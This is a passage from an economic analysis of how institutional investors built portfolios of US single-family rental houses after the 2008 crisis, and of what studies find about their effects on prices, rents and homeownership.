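Gete and Reher (2018), in *Mortgage Supply and Housing Rents*, dealt with this problem by looking for places where lenders pulled back for reasons unrelated to the local economy. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, regulators put some banks through stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe downturn, and those banks tightened their mortgage standards. Their share of mortgage applications in 2008 ranged from under 1 percent to 64 percent across metropolitan areas. The areas that relied on them most were more exposed to the tightening, and rents there had not been growing unusually fast before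 2010.

A 1-percentage-point rise in the share of mortgage applications that lenders refused increased yearly rent growth by 1.3 points. Homeownership fell, and investors turned more owner-occupied homes into rentals. House prices did not rise with rents, and the effect on prices was more negative for starter homes than for others. Refusing the family a mortgage eliminates its bid. It also forces the family to rent, and higher rents allow the fund to pay more. If the rent in the example rose by a tenth and expenses stayed the same, the fund's limit would rise from $150,000 to $174,000.

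But Gete and Reher also report that the average refusal rate in 2010–2014 was 1.6 percentage points below its 2008 level, and that the rate had risen in only 31 percent of metropolitan areas. This is evidence against blaming a nationwide refusal to lend, although 2008 was already a tight year and people who expect a refusal may never apply. The study also covers a later tightening than the one Erdmann describes, which was largely complete by 2009. Its measure of rental conversions includes purchases by landlords of every size.

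The most direct evidence on company buyers comes from Lambie-Hanson, Li and Slonkosky (2019), in *Institutional Investors and the U.S. Housing Recovery*. They estimated how much mortgage credit banks could supply in each of 935 counties, based on the financial health of the banks active there, and found that companies bought a smaller share of houses where credit was easier. In a 2018 draft, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues applied Gete and Reher's approach to zip codes in 20 large metropolitan areas and also linked tighter lending to more company buying.

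Lambie-Hanson and colleagues count nearly any company that bought a house as an institution. By this measure, companies' share of purchases rose from about 7 percent before the crisis to almost 14 percent in 2013. The 20 largest investors' share of purchases averaged only 1.47 percent in 2014. Most of the buyers who replaced families were therefore smaller, and many were individuals with cash. Lambie-Hanson and colleagues also mention other reasons for companies to buy, including poor returns on bonds, which led investors to seek income elsewhere.

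The timing suggests that tight credit was not enough to bring in the largest investors. Lending to people with middling credit scores had collapsed by 2009, but GAO found no investor with more than 1,000 houses even at the end of 2011. Erdmann notes that institutional buying slowed considerably between 2014 and 2020, while lending stayed tight. By then prices had recovered, so funds had to pay more for a house that earned the same rent. Tight lending very probably made room for company buyers by removing families from the bidding. Whether it mattered more than the investors' own financial strength is unproven, because none of these studies compares it with a change in the funds' financing costs.

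## How investment firms built portfolios of rental houses

Colin Wiel and Doug Brien bought their first houses to renovate and rent in 2009, and later formed Waypoint Homes. Most established property companies dismissed the idea that anyone could run such a business on a large scale, according to an article from PREA, an association of real estate investors. Their doubts were reasonable, because 200 separate houses have 200 roofs to maintain, and a plumber may spend more of the day driving than repairing, whereas an apartment building with 200 tenants has one roof and can have one manager. Colburn, Walter and Pfeiffer report in *Capitalizing on Collapse* that only about a quarter of rental houses belonged to portfolios of ten or more in 1996. By 2019 the large firms alone owned more than 200,000 houses, worth over $30 billion.

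### What changed

*Large-Scale Buy-to-Rent Investors in the Single-Family Housing Market* (Mills, Molloy and Zarutskie, 2019) gives three main reasons why these firms appeared when they did: many houses were for sale, mortgages were hard to get, and technology had lowered the cost of buying and managing houses. Tight lending also kept up demand for rentals.

Firms used fairly ordinary technology to choose and manage houses. GAO describes software that combines data on houses with an investor's target return, picks out suitable houses and calculates a price for each. Tenants can apply, pay rent and request repairs online.

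Molloy and Zarutskie (2013) found in *Business Investor Activity in the Single-Family-Housing Market* that most large buyers got their capital from private equity funds, which pool money from institutions and wealthy individuals. Giacoletti and colleagues add that capital was cheap because the Federal Reserve was holding short-term interest rates near zero, and that rents were high relative to house prices at the time.

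The largest firms came late, probably because they needed a few years to raise billions of dollars and hire people to run the houses. Cheap houses and tight credit were enough to attract smaller investors earlier. In yearly data from the Federal Reserve (2013), businesses that had bought between 3 and 199 houses since 2000 raised their share of home sales from 1.1 percent in 2007 to 4.2 percent in 2010. The share of those that had bought 200 or more rose from 0.3 to 0.9 percent over the same years and was still 1 percent in 2011, but it reached 2.4 percent in early 2013.

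### One purchase, from bid to bond

In 2011 B. Wayne Hughes, a co-founder of the self-storage company Public Storage, set up the business that became American Homes 4 Rent, one of the largest of the new landlords. Its stock market prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-11* (2013), describes how it chose houses. The company looked for areas with growing populations, strong rental demand and many distressed sales, where buying an existing house cost less than building a new one. There it preferred good school districts and above-average incomes. It wanted houses built after 1990 with at least three bedrooms and two bathrooms. It would bid no more than $400,000, and it avoided houses whose repairs would cost more than a quarter of their value.

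Next, a firm worked out how much it could spend on a house given the expected rent. American Homes 4 Rent's average house cost $173,327, including renovation and fees, and its average rent was $16,284 a year. (The two averages cover slightly different sets of houses, since many had no tenant yet.) If expenses took the same share of the rent as in the earlier example of a fund bidding against a family, about $10,200 a year would be left, a return of 5.9 percent. A firm that needed 7 percent from current rent alone could have spent only about $145,000. American Homes 4 Rent may have had lower expenses, but it was also counting on growth. It told investors in its prospectus that house prices had fallen too far in some markets and could recover.

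The bid had to be below $173,000 because that sum also had to cover other costs. Roughly $155,000 would go on the house and closing costs, $10,000 on renovation, and $8,000 on a 5 percent fee to Hughes's private company, which found and renovated the houses.

Like most large buyers, American Homes 4 Rent generally paid cash, so the seller didn't have to wait for a bank to approve a mortgage on the house. But the company borrowed some of that cash. It had raised about $1.2 billion by selling shares privately, and it could also draw up to $1 billion from a credit line with Wells Fargo. By July 2013 it owed $750 million on that line.

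Renovation usually meant new paint, flooring, appliances, blinds and landscaping, and took about 90 days. Then the company looked for a tenant. At the end of June 2013 it owned 17,949 houses, but only 9,882, or 55 percent, were rented. Another 5,499 were not ready to rent. The prospectus gives an occupancy rate of 97 percent, but this excludes renovated houses that had been empty for 90 days or less. Empty houses cost money, and Molloy and Zarutskie note that all three listed companies in the business made a loss in the second quarter of 2013.

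A firm that saved $10,200 a year would need about 17 years to buy its next house. Firms bought houses faster by borrowing against the ones they already owned. *The Emerging Economic Geography of Single-Family Rental Securitization* (Fields, Kohli and Schafran, 2016) explains how this works. A landlord takes out one mortgage on several thousand houses, and investors buy bonds backed by that mortgage. The landlord gets the money immediately and uses the tenants' rent to pay the bondholders. If it fails to pay, the bondholders can take the houses and sell them.

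Blackstone, the private equity firm that founded Invitation Homes, created the first of these bonds with Deutsche Bank in the autumn of 2013. The bond raised $479 million against more than 3,000 houses. Investors could choose among six layers, called tranches, with different levels of risk. The Center for American Progress (2014) describes it as the first security of its kind with a triple-A rating, the highest credit rating. By June 2015, eight firms had issued 21 such bonds, covering 84,142 houses worth $16.5 billion. The mortgages behind them totaled $11.4 billion, or 69 percent of the houses' value.

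At that ratio, a landlord could borrow about $120,000 against a house still worth the $173,000 it had cost. That would leave only $53,000 of the landlord's own money in the house, so it could eventually buy about three houses with the same capital instead of one. If prices had risen, it could borrow more.

The bonds also made the landlords more fragile. In mid-2013 the three listed companies had debts of no more than 19 percent of their assets, compared with about 55 percent at companies that owned apartments, but Molloy and Zarutskie warned that rent-backed bonds would encourage more borrowing. A landlord with too much debt might have to sell thousands of houses quickly, causing the kind of price fall it had once profited from.

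### Auctions, listings and bulk deals

The early buyers got many of their houses at foreclosure auctions, where a local official or trustee might offer a large number on the same day. The exact share bought at auction is known only for some companies and periods. American Homes 4 Rent bought about 512 houses in the first nine days of July 2013, 38 percent of them at auction. American Homes 4 Rent (2013) reported a share of about 55 percent for the whole quarter, when the company halved its purchases to about 2,900 houses while waiting to raise more capital. It cut back on listed houses and on areas with lower returns, presumably because auctions offered better bargains.

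It bought most of its other houses through estate agents, including short sales and houses on the Multiple Listing Service, the shared database where agents advertise homes. Lenders sell many bank-owned homes through the same database, so the company's figures don't show how many of its houses had already failed to sell at auction.

Bulk deals were quicker, but the buyer had to accept houses it would not have chosen. In 2013 Invitation Homes bought about 1,400 houses around Atlanta in one deal. Two years later it decided to sell about 1,300 of its cheaper houses there, most of which came from that deal, according to Fields and colleagues. The firms also bought from public agencies, though a federal pilot program sold only about 1,800 Fannie Mae houses to three winning bidders.

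As foreclosures declined, open listings replaced auctions as the firms' main source of houses. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, Invitation Homes (2022) wrote that it had bought most of its houses through the Multiple Listing Service, where any family could have bid for them.

GAO traced the previous owners of institutional investors' houses in six metropolitan areas from 2018 through 2024, counting only investors with at least 5,000 houses. Depending on the area, 17 to 35 percent of the houses came from owner-occupants, and 11 to 27 percent came from other owners, such as smaller landlords and people with second homes. At least 30 percent had already belonged to an institutional investor before 2018. The share that came from owner-occupants was therefore higher among houses that were new to institutional ownership.

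### How a few companies came to dominate

Blackstone founded Invitation Homes in 2012. By the time the company listed its shares in early 2017, it had spent about $10 billion on 48,000 houses, and the listing raised $1.54 billion (Fortune, 2017). American Homes 4 Rent had listed in August 2013. It raised $706 million at $16 a share, the bottom of its expected range, according to Renaissance Capital's *American Homes 4 Rent prices IPO at $16* (2013).

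The investment firms Colony Capital and Starwood Capital also entered the business after the crisis. Starwood's rental company combined with Waypoint, the business that Wiel and Brien had started, and then with Colony's. Docoh, a database of company filings, lists Starwood Waypoint Residential Trust, Colony Starwood Homes and Starwood Waypoint Homes among the company's former names. Invitation Homes completed its merger with Starwood Waypoint Homes on November 16, 2017, according to its annual results (Invitation Homes (2018)). American Homes 4 Rent had taken over American Residential Properties and its roughly 8,900 houses in early 2016. These mergers had combined the five largest investors of 2013 into two companies by the end of 2017.

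| Date | Owner | Houses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | American Homes 4 Rent | 17,949 | American Homes 4 Rent |
| September 2016 | Invitation Homes | 48,431 | Calculated Risk |
| September 2016 | American Homes 4 Rent | 48,158 | Calculated Risk |
| September 2016 | Colony Starwood Homes | 31,557 | Calculated Risk |
| September 2016 | Silver Bay Realty Trust | 8,974 | Calculated Risk |
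| September 2016 | Tricon American Homes | 8,006 | Calculated Risk |
| End of 2018 | Invitation Homes and American Homes 4 Rent together | 130,000 | Colburn and colleagues |
| September 2021 | Invitation Homes | About 80,000 | Invitation Homes |
| End of 2022 | Five largest investors together | About 300,000 | GAO |

Silver Bay also started early, through predecessors that began buying in 2009. Tricon, a Canadian company, expanded mainly from 2014 or 2015, after the best bargains had gone. Blackstone sold its last shares in Invitation Homes in 2019 and bought Tricon in 2024.

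These listings and mergers let the original investors cash out without offering any of the houses for sale to families. Molloy and Zarutskie report that many large buyers had planned from the beginning to sell whole portfolios, along with the staff and systems that managed them, to owners who would keep renting out the houses. Tax rules also discourage quick resales. According to Giacoletti and colleagues, a REIT that regularly makes such sales can face penalties of up to 100 percent of the gain.

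### Where they bought

Most of the buying took place in a few southern and western cities. Molloy and Zarutskie give these shares of all homes sold in 2012:

| Metropolitan area | All business investors | Investors with more than 200 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 16.4% | 7.9% |
| Phoenix | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| Las Vegas | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Tampa | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| Charlotte | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| Chicago | 4.1% | 1.5% |
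| Detroit | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| New York | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Investors tended to buy where houses were cheap relative to rents. Atlanta and Phoenix attracted even more investors than their prices and rents would predict, probably in part because of their many foreclosures. For every home listed for sale, there were about 5 properties up for foreclosure auction in Atlanta and 6.5 in Phoenix, compared with 2.6 nationally.

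Investors considered more than rent relative to the cost of a house when choosing cities. Based on figures in American Homes 4 Rent's prospectus, a year's rent was 11.8 percent of the cost of a house in greater Chicago and 8.3 percent in Phoenix. Higher local expenses may have offset some of Chicago's advantage. Investors also cared about future growth, and many mentioned the outlook for jobs, which was better in Atlanta and Phoenix than in Detroit or Cleveland.

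The houses behind the first 15 rent-backed bonds fit this explanation. Florida, California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas had 82.5 percent of the houses. Texas alone had 12 percent despite having few foreclosures, while New Jersey, Ohio and Michigan had many foreclosures but hardly any of the houses. Prices had fallen by an average of 39 percent from their peak in areas with more than 1,000 of the houses, compared with 27 percent in areas with between 10 and 250. Fields and colleagues conclude that the firms wanted fairly new suburban houses whose prices had crashed but were likely to recover. A wave of forced sales in a declining city might therefore attract few large buyers, even at very low prices.

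Landlords save money by keeping their houses within a metropolitan area close together. Invitation Homes aimed for density and by 2022 had about 80,000 houses in 16 markets, an average of roughly 5,000 in each. But American Homes 4 Rent preferred to spread its risk and in 2013 had 17,949 houses in 41 markets.

Giacoletti and colleagues found that the listed companies' houses usually form a ring around the city center, with few in the center or the outermost suburbs. By 2021 the companies held larger shares in zip codes with more foreclosures in 2010, and in those with younger and poorer residents. But according to an analysis of company filings cited by GAO, most of the houses are in moderate- and higher-income neighborhoods. Both findings can be true if the companies bought in the cheaper suburbs but avoided the poorest areas.

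### Buying without a foreclosure wave

Rising prices made the original business harder. Colburn and colleagues report that the large listed companies bought fewer houses and sold more from 2015 to 2018. Single-family REITs grew from almost no houses in 2010 to about 150,000 in 2016, but added only about 30,000 over the next five years. Invitation Homes bought 937 houses in 2018 and about 6,400 more by September 2021, but its portfolio stayed at about 80,000, so it must have sold nearly as many as it bought.

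Lee and Wylie (2024) count almost 400,000 houses owned by large investors by 2021, up from almost none around 2010. Much of the growth after 2016 probably came from private companies, which the REIT figures leave out.

Some of the fastest growth in institutional investors' holdings in GAO's six metropolitan areas came from 2021 through 2023, when no wave of foreclosures was supplying cheap houses. From 2018 to 2024, these holdings grew by 177 percent in Phoenix, 114 percent in Dallas and more than 145 percent in both Jacksonville and Nashville. In late 2022, institutional investors made up about a quarter of all house buyers in Atlanta and Jacksonville, according to the American Economic Liberties Project (2026), a group that campaigns against corporate concentration. A share that high may include many smaller investors.

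These buyers were not getting fire-sale prices. Invitation Homes paid an average of $275,660 a house in 2020 and $373,995 in the first nine months of 2021. Gorback, Qian and Zhu (2024) attribute the arrival of later investors partly to falling bond yields, which made rental income more attractive, and partly to rising rents and house prices after years of too little building. The effect of falling yields resembles the earlier example in which a fund outbids a family because its capital has become cheaper. The firms could expand without a foreclosure crisis once they had the staff, software and access to capital.

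These firms may also be less likely than earlier investors to sell in a slump. Garriga, Gete and colleagues (2026) compared deed records from two housing booms and found that investors had moved from borrowing to buy and quickly resell houses toward paying cash and renting them out. In their model, investors who depend on rent withstand a fall in prices better than those who depend on debt and resale. This finding applies less well to landlords that paid cash but later borrowed heavily against the houses.

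Investors' holdings fell in all six of GAO's areas in 2024, two years before Congress limited further purchases by large owners. Investors sold some houses to one another or to smaller landlords, but they sold many to people who would live in them. These owner-occupants bought an average of 64 percent of the houses investors sold each year in Nashville and 38 percent in Seattle. Sales were a small part of total holdings, peaking at about 8 percent in Cincinnati in 2023.

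### Building instead of buying

Some firms responded to higher prices by turning to build-to-rent, new houses intended for tenants from the start. *Single-Family Rentals*, by the property research firm Green Street, explains that landlords could no longer buy existing houses for much less than it would cost to build them. Suppose a house costs $220,000 to build. No landlord would build it if a similar foreclosed house sold for $155,000 and needed $10,000 of work. But if the older house costs $230,000, the new one is cheaper and should need fewer repairs.

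Companies including American Homes 4 Rent and Starwood Waypoint began to consider this approach, and landlords partnered with homebuilders to buy finished houses. In GAO's study, new construction between 2018 and 2024 supplied nearly 15 percent of institutional investors' houses in Nashville but less than 1 percent in Cincinnati.

Build-to-rent doesn't take an existing home from a family, and an industry representative told GAO that it therefore doesn't affect opportunities for homeownership. Officials at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae, disagreed because builders could have sold the same houses to people who wanted to live in them. The effect on homeownership depends on what would have happened without the landlord's order. If the builder could not have found enough buyers with mortgages, the order adds houses that would not otherwise exist. If land or workers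 are scarce and families are ready to buy, the order mostly changes who owns the houses.

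## What institutional buying did to prices, rents and homeownership

After 2012, house prices and rents rose faster where large landlords bought than in the rest of the country. This doesn't prove that the landlords caused the increases. *The Impact of Institutional Investors on Homeownership and Neighborhood Access* (Coven, 2024) quotes a filing in which Invitation Homes told investors that it had picked markets where it expected strong population and job growth and little new building. Prices in such markets would probably have gone up anyway.

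In a hypothetical city, a house costs $150,000 in 2012 in both of two suburbs, Eastfield and Westfield. A landlord buys 300 houses in Eastfield because a hospital is about to open there, and none in Westfield. By 2021 a house costs $300,000 in Eastfield and $250,000 in Westfield. The $50,000 gap combines the effect of the hospital with any effect of the landlord's purchases.

### Separating the landlord from the hospital

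Giacoletti and colleagues used a long-difference comparison. They measured how much each zip code changed between 2012 and 2021, and compared zip codes in the same metropolitan area. This removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole area, such as a strong regional economy. It doesn't remove the effect of local causes, such as a hospital that helped only one suburb, so they also tested whether the changes grew with the number of houses the landlords held. If landlords raise prices, prices should rise more in a zip code where they own 3 percent of the houses than in one where they own 0.1 percent. If they are only good at picking neighborhoods, prices should rise faster wherever they own any houses. The test can still mislead if landlords buy most heavily where they are most confident that prices will rise.

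To estimate how landlords' purchases affected prices, researchers can use only the purchases explained by an instrumental variable, which is something that led landlords to buy in some neighborhoods but had no other effect on prices there. Gorback, Qian and Zhu (2025), in *The Impact of Institutional Owners on Housing Markets*, built one from the types of houses in each neighborhood in 1990 and later investment in property-management software. Large landlords prefer mid-sized, three-bedroom houses more than small landlords do, so better software should have drawn them to neighborhoods that already had many such houses.

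This method fails if something else happened to the same neighborhoods at the same time. The pandemic could be one such event, because people who suddenly worked from home wanted the same kind of house as the landlords. Gorback and colleagues compared neighborhoods within the same county and year. They also checked suitable neighborhoods that the landlords never entered, and prices there did not follow the same pattern. This is some evidence that the landlords affected prices, but they may have avoided those neighborhoods because the areas had poor prospects.

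Lambie-Hanson and colleagues also used instrumental variables. Their instruments were their measure of how much mortgage credit local banks could supply and the share of foreclosure sales covered by First Look, a program that let families and nonprofits bid on some bank-owned homes before investors could.

An equilibrium model is a set of equations for how families, builders and landlords respond to prices and rents. Coven fitted one to data from Georgia and ran it from 2012 with and without three large landlords. In the model, landlords prefer places where they expect rents to grow, so growth that would have happened anyway appears in both runs. The results depend partly on how builders respond to prices, which Coven takes from estimates that, according to Gorback and colleagues, cover 2000 to 2010. Many builders failed in the crisis. If the survivors responded less to rising prices after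 2012 than those estimates imply, the model understates how much the landlords raised prices and reduced homeownership.

Billings and Soliman (2025), in *The social spillovers of homeownership*, compared houses close to an institutional purchase with houses slightly farther away. *The Erosion of Homeownership and Minority Wealth* (2023), an earlier version of the study, compared houses within 500 feet with houses 500 to 1,000 feet away. Neighbors share the same schools and hospital, so these can't explain a difference between the two groups. But the comparison also misses any effect the landlord has on the whole neighborhood.

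| Study | Area and years | Whose purchases count | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambie-Hanson and colleagues | US counties, 2006–2014 | Nearly any company | Instrumental variables |
| Gorback and colleagues | US neighborhoods (census tracts), 2010–2022 | 58 rental companies | Instrumental variable |
| Giacoletti and colleagues | Zip codes in 16 states, 2012–2021 | Single-family REITs | Long difference |
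| Coven | Georgia, from 2012 | Three simulated large landlords | Equilibrium model |
| Billings and Soliman | Charlotte's county, 2011–2021 | Owners of at least 100 houses | Distance from a purchase |

### House prices

Lambie-Hanson and colleagues attribute 58 percent of the increase in inflation-adjusted house price growth between 2006 and 2014 to the rise in company buyers, though most of these buyers were not large landlords. The effect was stronger in cities where new housing is hard to build. Company buyers also helped bank-owned homes sell faster, reduced vacancies and raised construction employment. The price effect fits the cash-in-the-market rule, by which extra buyers with cash raise prices when families can't borrow.

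Looking at individual streets, Ganduri, Xiao and Xiao found that the values of neighboring homes rose when institutions bought distressed homes, as reported in DS News' *How Institutional Housing Investors Shaped Recovery*. Billings and Soliman found the opposite around Charlotte, where homes near an institutional purchase lost about 1 percent of their value relative to those slightly farther away, and the loss grew over time. Campbell and colleagues used a similar method in Massachusetts and found that a nearby foreclosure had an effect of about the same size.

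Both results can be right because the houses were different before the sale. An empty foreclosed house hurts its neighbors, and a landlord who repairs and rents it removes that harm. If the landlord buys a well-kept house from a family that lived there, there is no such harm to remove, and upkeep may get worse. Billings and Soliman found less maintenance and more crime near institutional purchases. University of Colorado Boulder's *How institutional investors are reshaping American neighborhoods* (2025) gives the increases as 2 percent for property crime, 3 percent for violent crime and 9 percent for drug offenses. The researchers believe both the landlords' practices and the change in residents contributed.

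In the 2023 version, the price declines occurred only in Black neighborhoods and were larger for purchases made later, when fewer foreclosed homes were for sale. Local investors who probably rented out their houses also seemed to lower the prices of neighboring homes, but by less, and the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. Some of the harm may therefore come from replacing owners with tenants, whoever the landlord is.

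Giacoletti and colleagues find a small increase in prices across whole zip codes. Where REITs' share of houses grew by an extra 0.4 percentage points, or four houses in every thousand, prices grew 0.14 percentage points faster per year. That difference in REITs' share is one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation. The median growth rate in prices at the time was 6.7 percent. At that rate, a $150,000 house would be worth about $269,000 after nine years, and the extra growth would add about $3,200.

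Other evidence from the same study also suggests a small effect. Where REITs expanded more, sellers got slightly less relative to their asking price, which suggests that the REITs weren't setting off bidding wars. Homes there took as long to sell as elsewhere. The effect on prices was not clearly larger where building is difficult, although extra demand should raise prices most in those places. Part of the small price increase may therefore come from the REITs' choice of neighborhoods. Mistakes in tracing ownership could hide a larger effect, but they would have to account for half of the measured variation to hide one nearly three times as large.

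Gorback and colleagues estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the rental companies' share of houses increases prices by about 12 percent, much more than the 3 percent or so over nine years implied by Giacoletti and colleagues. Few neighborhoods changed that fast. The average yearly rise in the share was only 0.02 points, which would add about 0.24 points to yearly price growth. The estimated effect of a one-point rise was smaller, at about 6 percent, among neighborhoods where the companies owned houses in 2022.

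Part of the remaining gap may arise because Gorback and colleagues, by their own account, probably undercount the companies' holdings. If a neighborhood has 200 institutional houses and they find only 100, they may attribute the effect of all 200 to those 100, making the effect of each house look twice as large. Giacoletti and colleagues could instead understate the effect, because they compare zip codes within a metropolitan area and so would miss a price increase that spread across all of Atlanta.

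Large landlords caused 20 percent of the price increase in the tenth of markets where they bought most heavily, according to the newer estimates on Coven's website, *Yours Truly*. Where they bought a smaller share of the houses, almost all of the local increase would have happened without them, according to Coven's 2024 draft.

### Rents and tenants

A landlord who buys a house from its occupants and rents it out adds a home to the rental market, which should lower rents. But a landlord who owns many of the rentals in an area may be able to charge more because tenants have fewer alternatives. Coven found that seven large companies together held up to 78 percent of the rental market in some neighborhoods.

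Coven's model includes both effects, and the extra supply has the larger one. Large landlords spend a smaller share of their rental income on property taxes, insurance and running costs than small ones do. Their costs per house also don't seem to rise as they grow, so they keep adding rentals. In the 2024 draft, rents fall by 0.7 percent for each percentage point of the rental stock that large landlords own. If they owned 5 percent, a $1,400 rent would be about $49 lower.

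Mergers offer a more direct test of market power because they combine two landlords' houses without adding rentals. Gurun, Wu, Xiao and Xiao (2023) studied three mergers between December 2015 and November 2017. They found, according to Gorback and colleagues, that rents rose slightly where a merger gave one landlord a larger share of the neighborhood. When Coven simulated a merger, rents rose by a median of 0.8 percent where the two landlords overlapped, or about $11 a month on a $1,400 rent. That increase is similar to the one Gurun and colleagues found.

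Market power may not explain all of that increase, because Gurun and colleagues also found that crime fell, which would make tenants willing to pay more. The drop in crime seems to contradict the Charlotte results, but a merger changes who manages existing rentals, while Billings and Soliman studied houses that mostly changed from owner-occupied to rented. A landlord with 40 houses in a neighborhood has more reason to pay for security than one with two. Merger studies begin after the landlords have built their portfolios, so they can't show what happened to rents when those landlords first arrived.

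Gorback and colleagues found no clear effect on rents over 2010–2022 as a whole. Their estimate was positive for the full sample and negative in the neighborhoods where the companies owned the most houses, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. They list four other recent studies of the large rental companies, three of which find that rents fell: Coven's, Chang's *Diversifying the Suburbs* (2024), which uses data from four southern states, and an earlier version of Barbieri and Dobbels's (2025) model of Atlanta.

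The new rentals also changed who could live in these suburbs. Coven found that tenants of institutional houses came from areas with lower incomes and lower middle-school math scores. Chang found that an increase in rental houses gave younger and non-White households better access to desirable neighborhoods. Renting may be the only way for a family that can't get a mortgage to live in a particular school district.

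Gorback and colleagues took their rent data from listings, which would leave out fees that a landlord adds later. According to Coven, the Federal Trade Commission fined Invitation Homes in 2024 for deceptive fees. If large landlords charge more in fees than small ones, tenants may pay more in total even where advertised rents are lower.

Tenants of large landlords may also be less secure. Coven notes that Raymond and colleagues (2018) found corporate landlords in Atlanta more likely to evict than others. Large companies may start eviction proceedings automatically after a missed payment, while someone with two houses might wait a few weeks. But the large companies' tenants may also have less money to fall back on, since many came from poorer areas. Only a comparison of tenants with similar finances could separate these explanations. Coven's model leaves out evictions, so its finding that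 renters gained from lower rents excludes the harm to tenants who were evicted.

### Homeownership and the supply of houses

When large landlords buy 100 houses, the number of owner-occupied homes can fall by less than 100, because their demand raises prices, which encourages builders to build more and small landlords to sell. In Coven's newer estimates, 100 purchases add 50 rentals on net and remove 22 owner-occupied homes. These estimates imply that small landlords gave up 50 rentals and builders added about 28 houses.

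If this ratio held for the nearly 450,000 houses that GAO counted in 2022, there would be about 100,000 fewer owner-occupied homes, which would lower the national homeownership rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from a model of one state.

Gorback and colleagues' main estimate is that a one-percentage-point rise in the rental companies' share of houses lowers the homeownership rate by about three points. This is hard to believe at face value because it implies that each purchase removes about three households from homeownership, when buying a house can take only that one house from an owner. Undercounting could explain some of this. Smaller landlords may also follow the large ones. In the 2023 version of their study, Billings and Soliman found 2 percent more rentals near institutional purchases. The instrument may also pick up purchases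 by other landlords who liked the same houses and used the same software.

Their transaction records show that the 58 companies bought 319,010 homes from owner-occupants between 2010 and 2022 and sold 68,492 to them. The net transfer of about 250,000 homes equals roughly 0.2 percentage points of the homeownership rate. Gorback and colleagues estimate that the companies reduced national homeownership by 0.32 percent. By any of these measures, the large companies account for only a small part of the 6.3-point fall described earlier.

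Lambie-Hanson and colleagues, by contrast, attribute 75 percent of the fall in homeownership rates from 2006 to 2014 to institutional buyers. Their broad definition explains part of the difference, but their method may also overstate the effect. Mortgage credit is a valid instrument only if it affects homeownership solely through company buying, but a family refused a mortgage is kept from owning a home even if no company bids. First Look has a similar weakness because it helped families directly as well as holding investors back. For prices, the method would instead understate the effect, because tight credit also lowers prices and would hide some of the increase caused by companies.

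Giacoletti and colleagues report more reassuring findings about access to ownership. Mortgage approval rates were not lower in zip codes where REITs expanded, and buyers there did not need higher credit scores or larger down payments. The number of houses owned by individuals grew at about the same rate as the total number of houses. But individuals include small landlords, so this count can't show whether more people owned the homes they lived in. The mortgage data also leave out families who never applied because they expected to lose to a cash buyer.

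An extra 0.4 points of REIT ownership went with roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points more growth in the number of houses. Much of that extra growth appeared wherever REITs owned any houses at all, which suggests that REITs chose growing suburbs. The result is therefore consistent with the response from builders that Coven's model predicts, but is only weak evidence for it.

Homeownership losses were much larger in some places. Billings and Soliman estimated in 2023 that institutional purchases lowered the homeownership rate by almost 2 percentage points in Charlotte's county and by 4 points in its Black neighborhoods. If these figures are simply counts of houses converted to rentals, they overstate the loss, because new building would have offset some of it. The American Economic Liberties Project (2026), a campaign group, says that institutional investors may have caused as much as 25 percent of Atlanta's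 decline in homeownership after the financial crisis. That is an upper limit, but a large local effect is plausible because these investors own about a quarter of the metropolitan area's rental houses.

### A purchase in 2012 and a purchase in 2021

The same landlord can have different effects depending on when it buys. Imagine that in 2012 a house in Eastfield has been empty for a year after a foreclosure, and no local family can get a mortgage. The landlord buys it for $110,000, repairs it and finds a tenant. The town gains a rental, and no family loses a chance to buy. In 2021 the owners of the house next door put it up for sale, and three families with approved mortgages offer around $300,000. The landlord buys it for $310,000 and rents it out. The town again gains a rental, but it loses an owner-occupied home, the sale price is higher and all three families go on to bid for other houses.

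The prices landlords paid fit this contrast. Gorback and colleagues cite research showing that cash buyers typically get a discount of about 11 percent, and early landlords bought many of their houses out of foreclosure. Chang found that landlords paid a 9 percent premium when they bought from owners who lived in the homes.

Gorback and colleagues also estimated the effects separately for three periods.

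| Period | Prices | Rents | Homeownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Little change | Fell | Fell |
| 2015–2019 | Slightly lower, but not clearly so | Stabilized | Stabilized |
| 2020–2022 | Rose | Rose | Fell most |

The rise in prices and rents in the full sample comes mainly from the pandemic years. The effect on homeownership was also more than twice as large then as in 2010–2014. Gorback and colleagues suggest that large landlords were more willing to outbid others, and that software helped them raise rents when demand surged. But their instrument is least reliable in the pandemic years, because they describe the neighborhoods with rising prices as suited to remote work, and families would have bid more for houses there even without large landlords.

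The decline in homeownership in 2010–2014 shows that my first Eastfield example is too simple. If no family could have bought the foreclosed houses, sales to landlords would not have affected homeownership. Some families evidently could have bought them, either right away with cash or a mortgage, or a year or two later when lending eased or their credit recovered. Once a large landlord owns a house, families rarely get another chance to buy it. Of the homes that the 58 companies sold, 64 percent went to other companies in the group, partly through mergers, and only 22 percent went to owner-occupants.

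The early results for prices are harder to reconcile. Gorback and colleagues find almost no effect in 2010–2014, but Lambie-Hanson and colleagues find a large one for a period that includes those years. Gorback and colleagues suggest that the landlords were supporting prices that would otherwise have collapsed, but their method estimates the difference the landlords made, so such support should have appeared as an increase. The studies' different definitions of an investor are a better explanation, because most of the company buyers that Lambie-Hanson and colleagues counted were not among the 58 landlords in the Gorback study. Garriga, Gete and Tsouderou (2023), in *The Economic Effects of Real Estate Investors*, found that small and medium-sized investors who buy through companies also raised price growth, especially among the cheapest homes. Smaller companies may therefore have caused much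 of the effect on prices that the public debate attributes to Wall Street.

### What holds across the methods

The most consistent finding is that large landlords turn owner-occupied houses into rentals. Transaction records, neighborhood studies and models all show this. *The Expansion and Dynamic Equilibrium Effects of Institutional Landlords* (Wang and Zhai, 2025) describes the same shift, which leaves households with less access to ownership but more choice as renters. The number of owners lost per purchase is much less certain. Coven's estimate of 22 owners lost per 100 purchases is more plausible than a one-for-one loss, because builders and small landlords respond to the purchases, but the loss would be higher where little land is left to build on.

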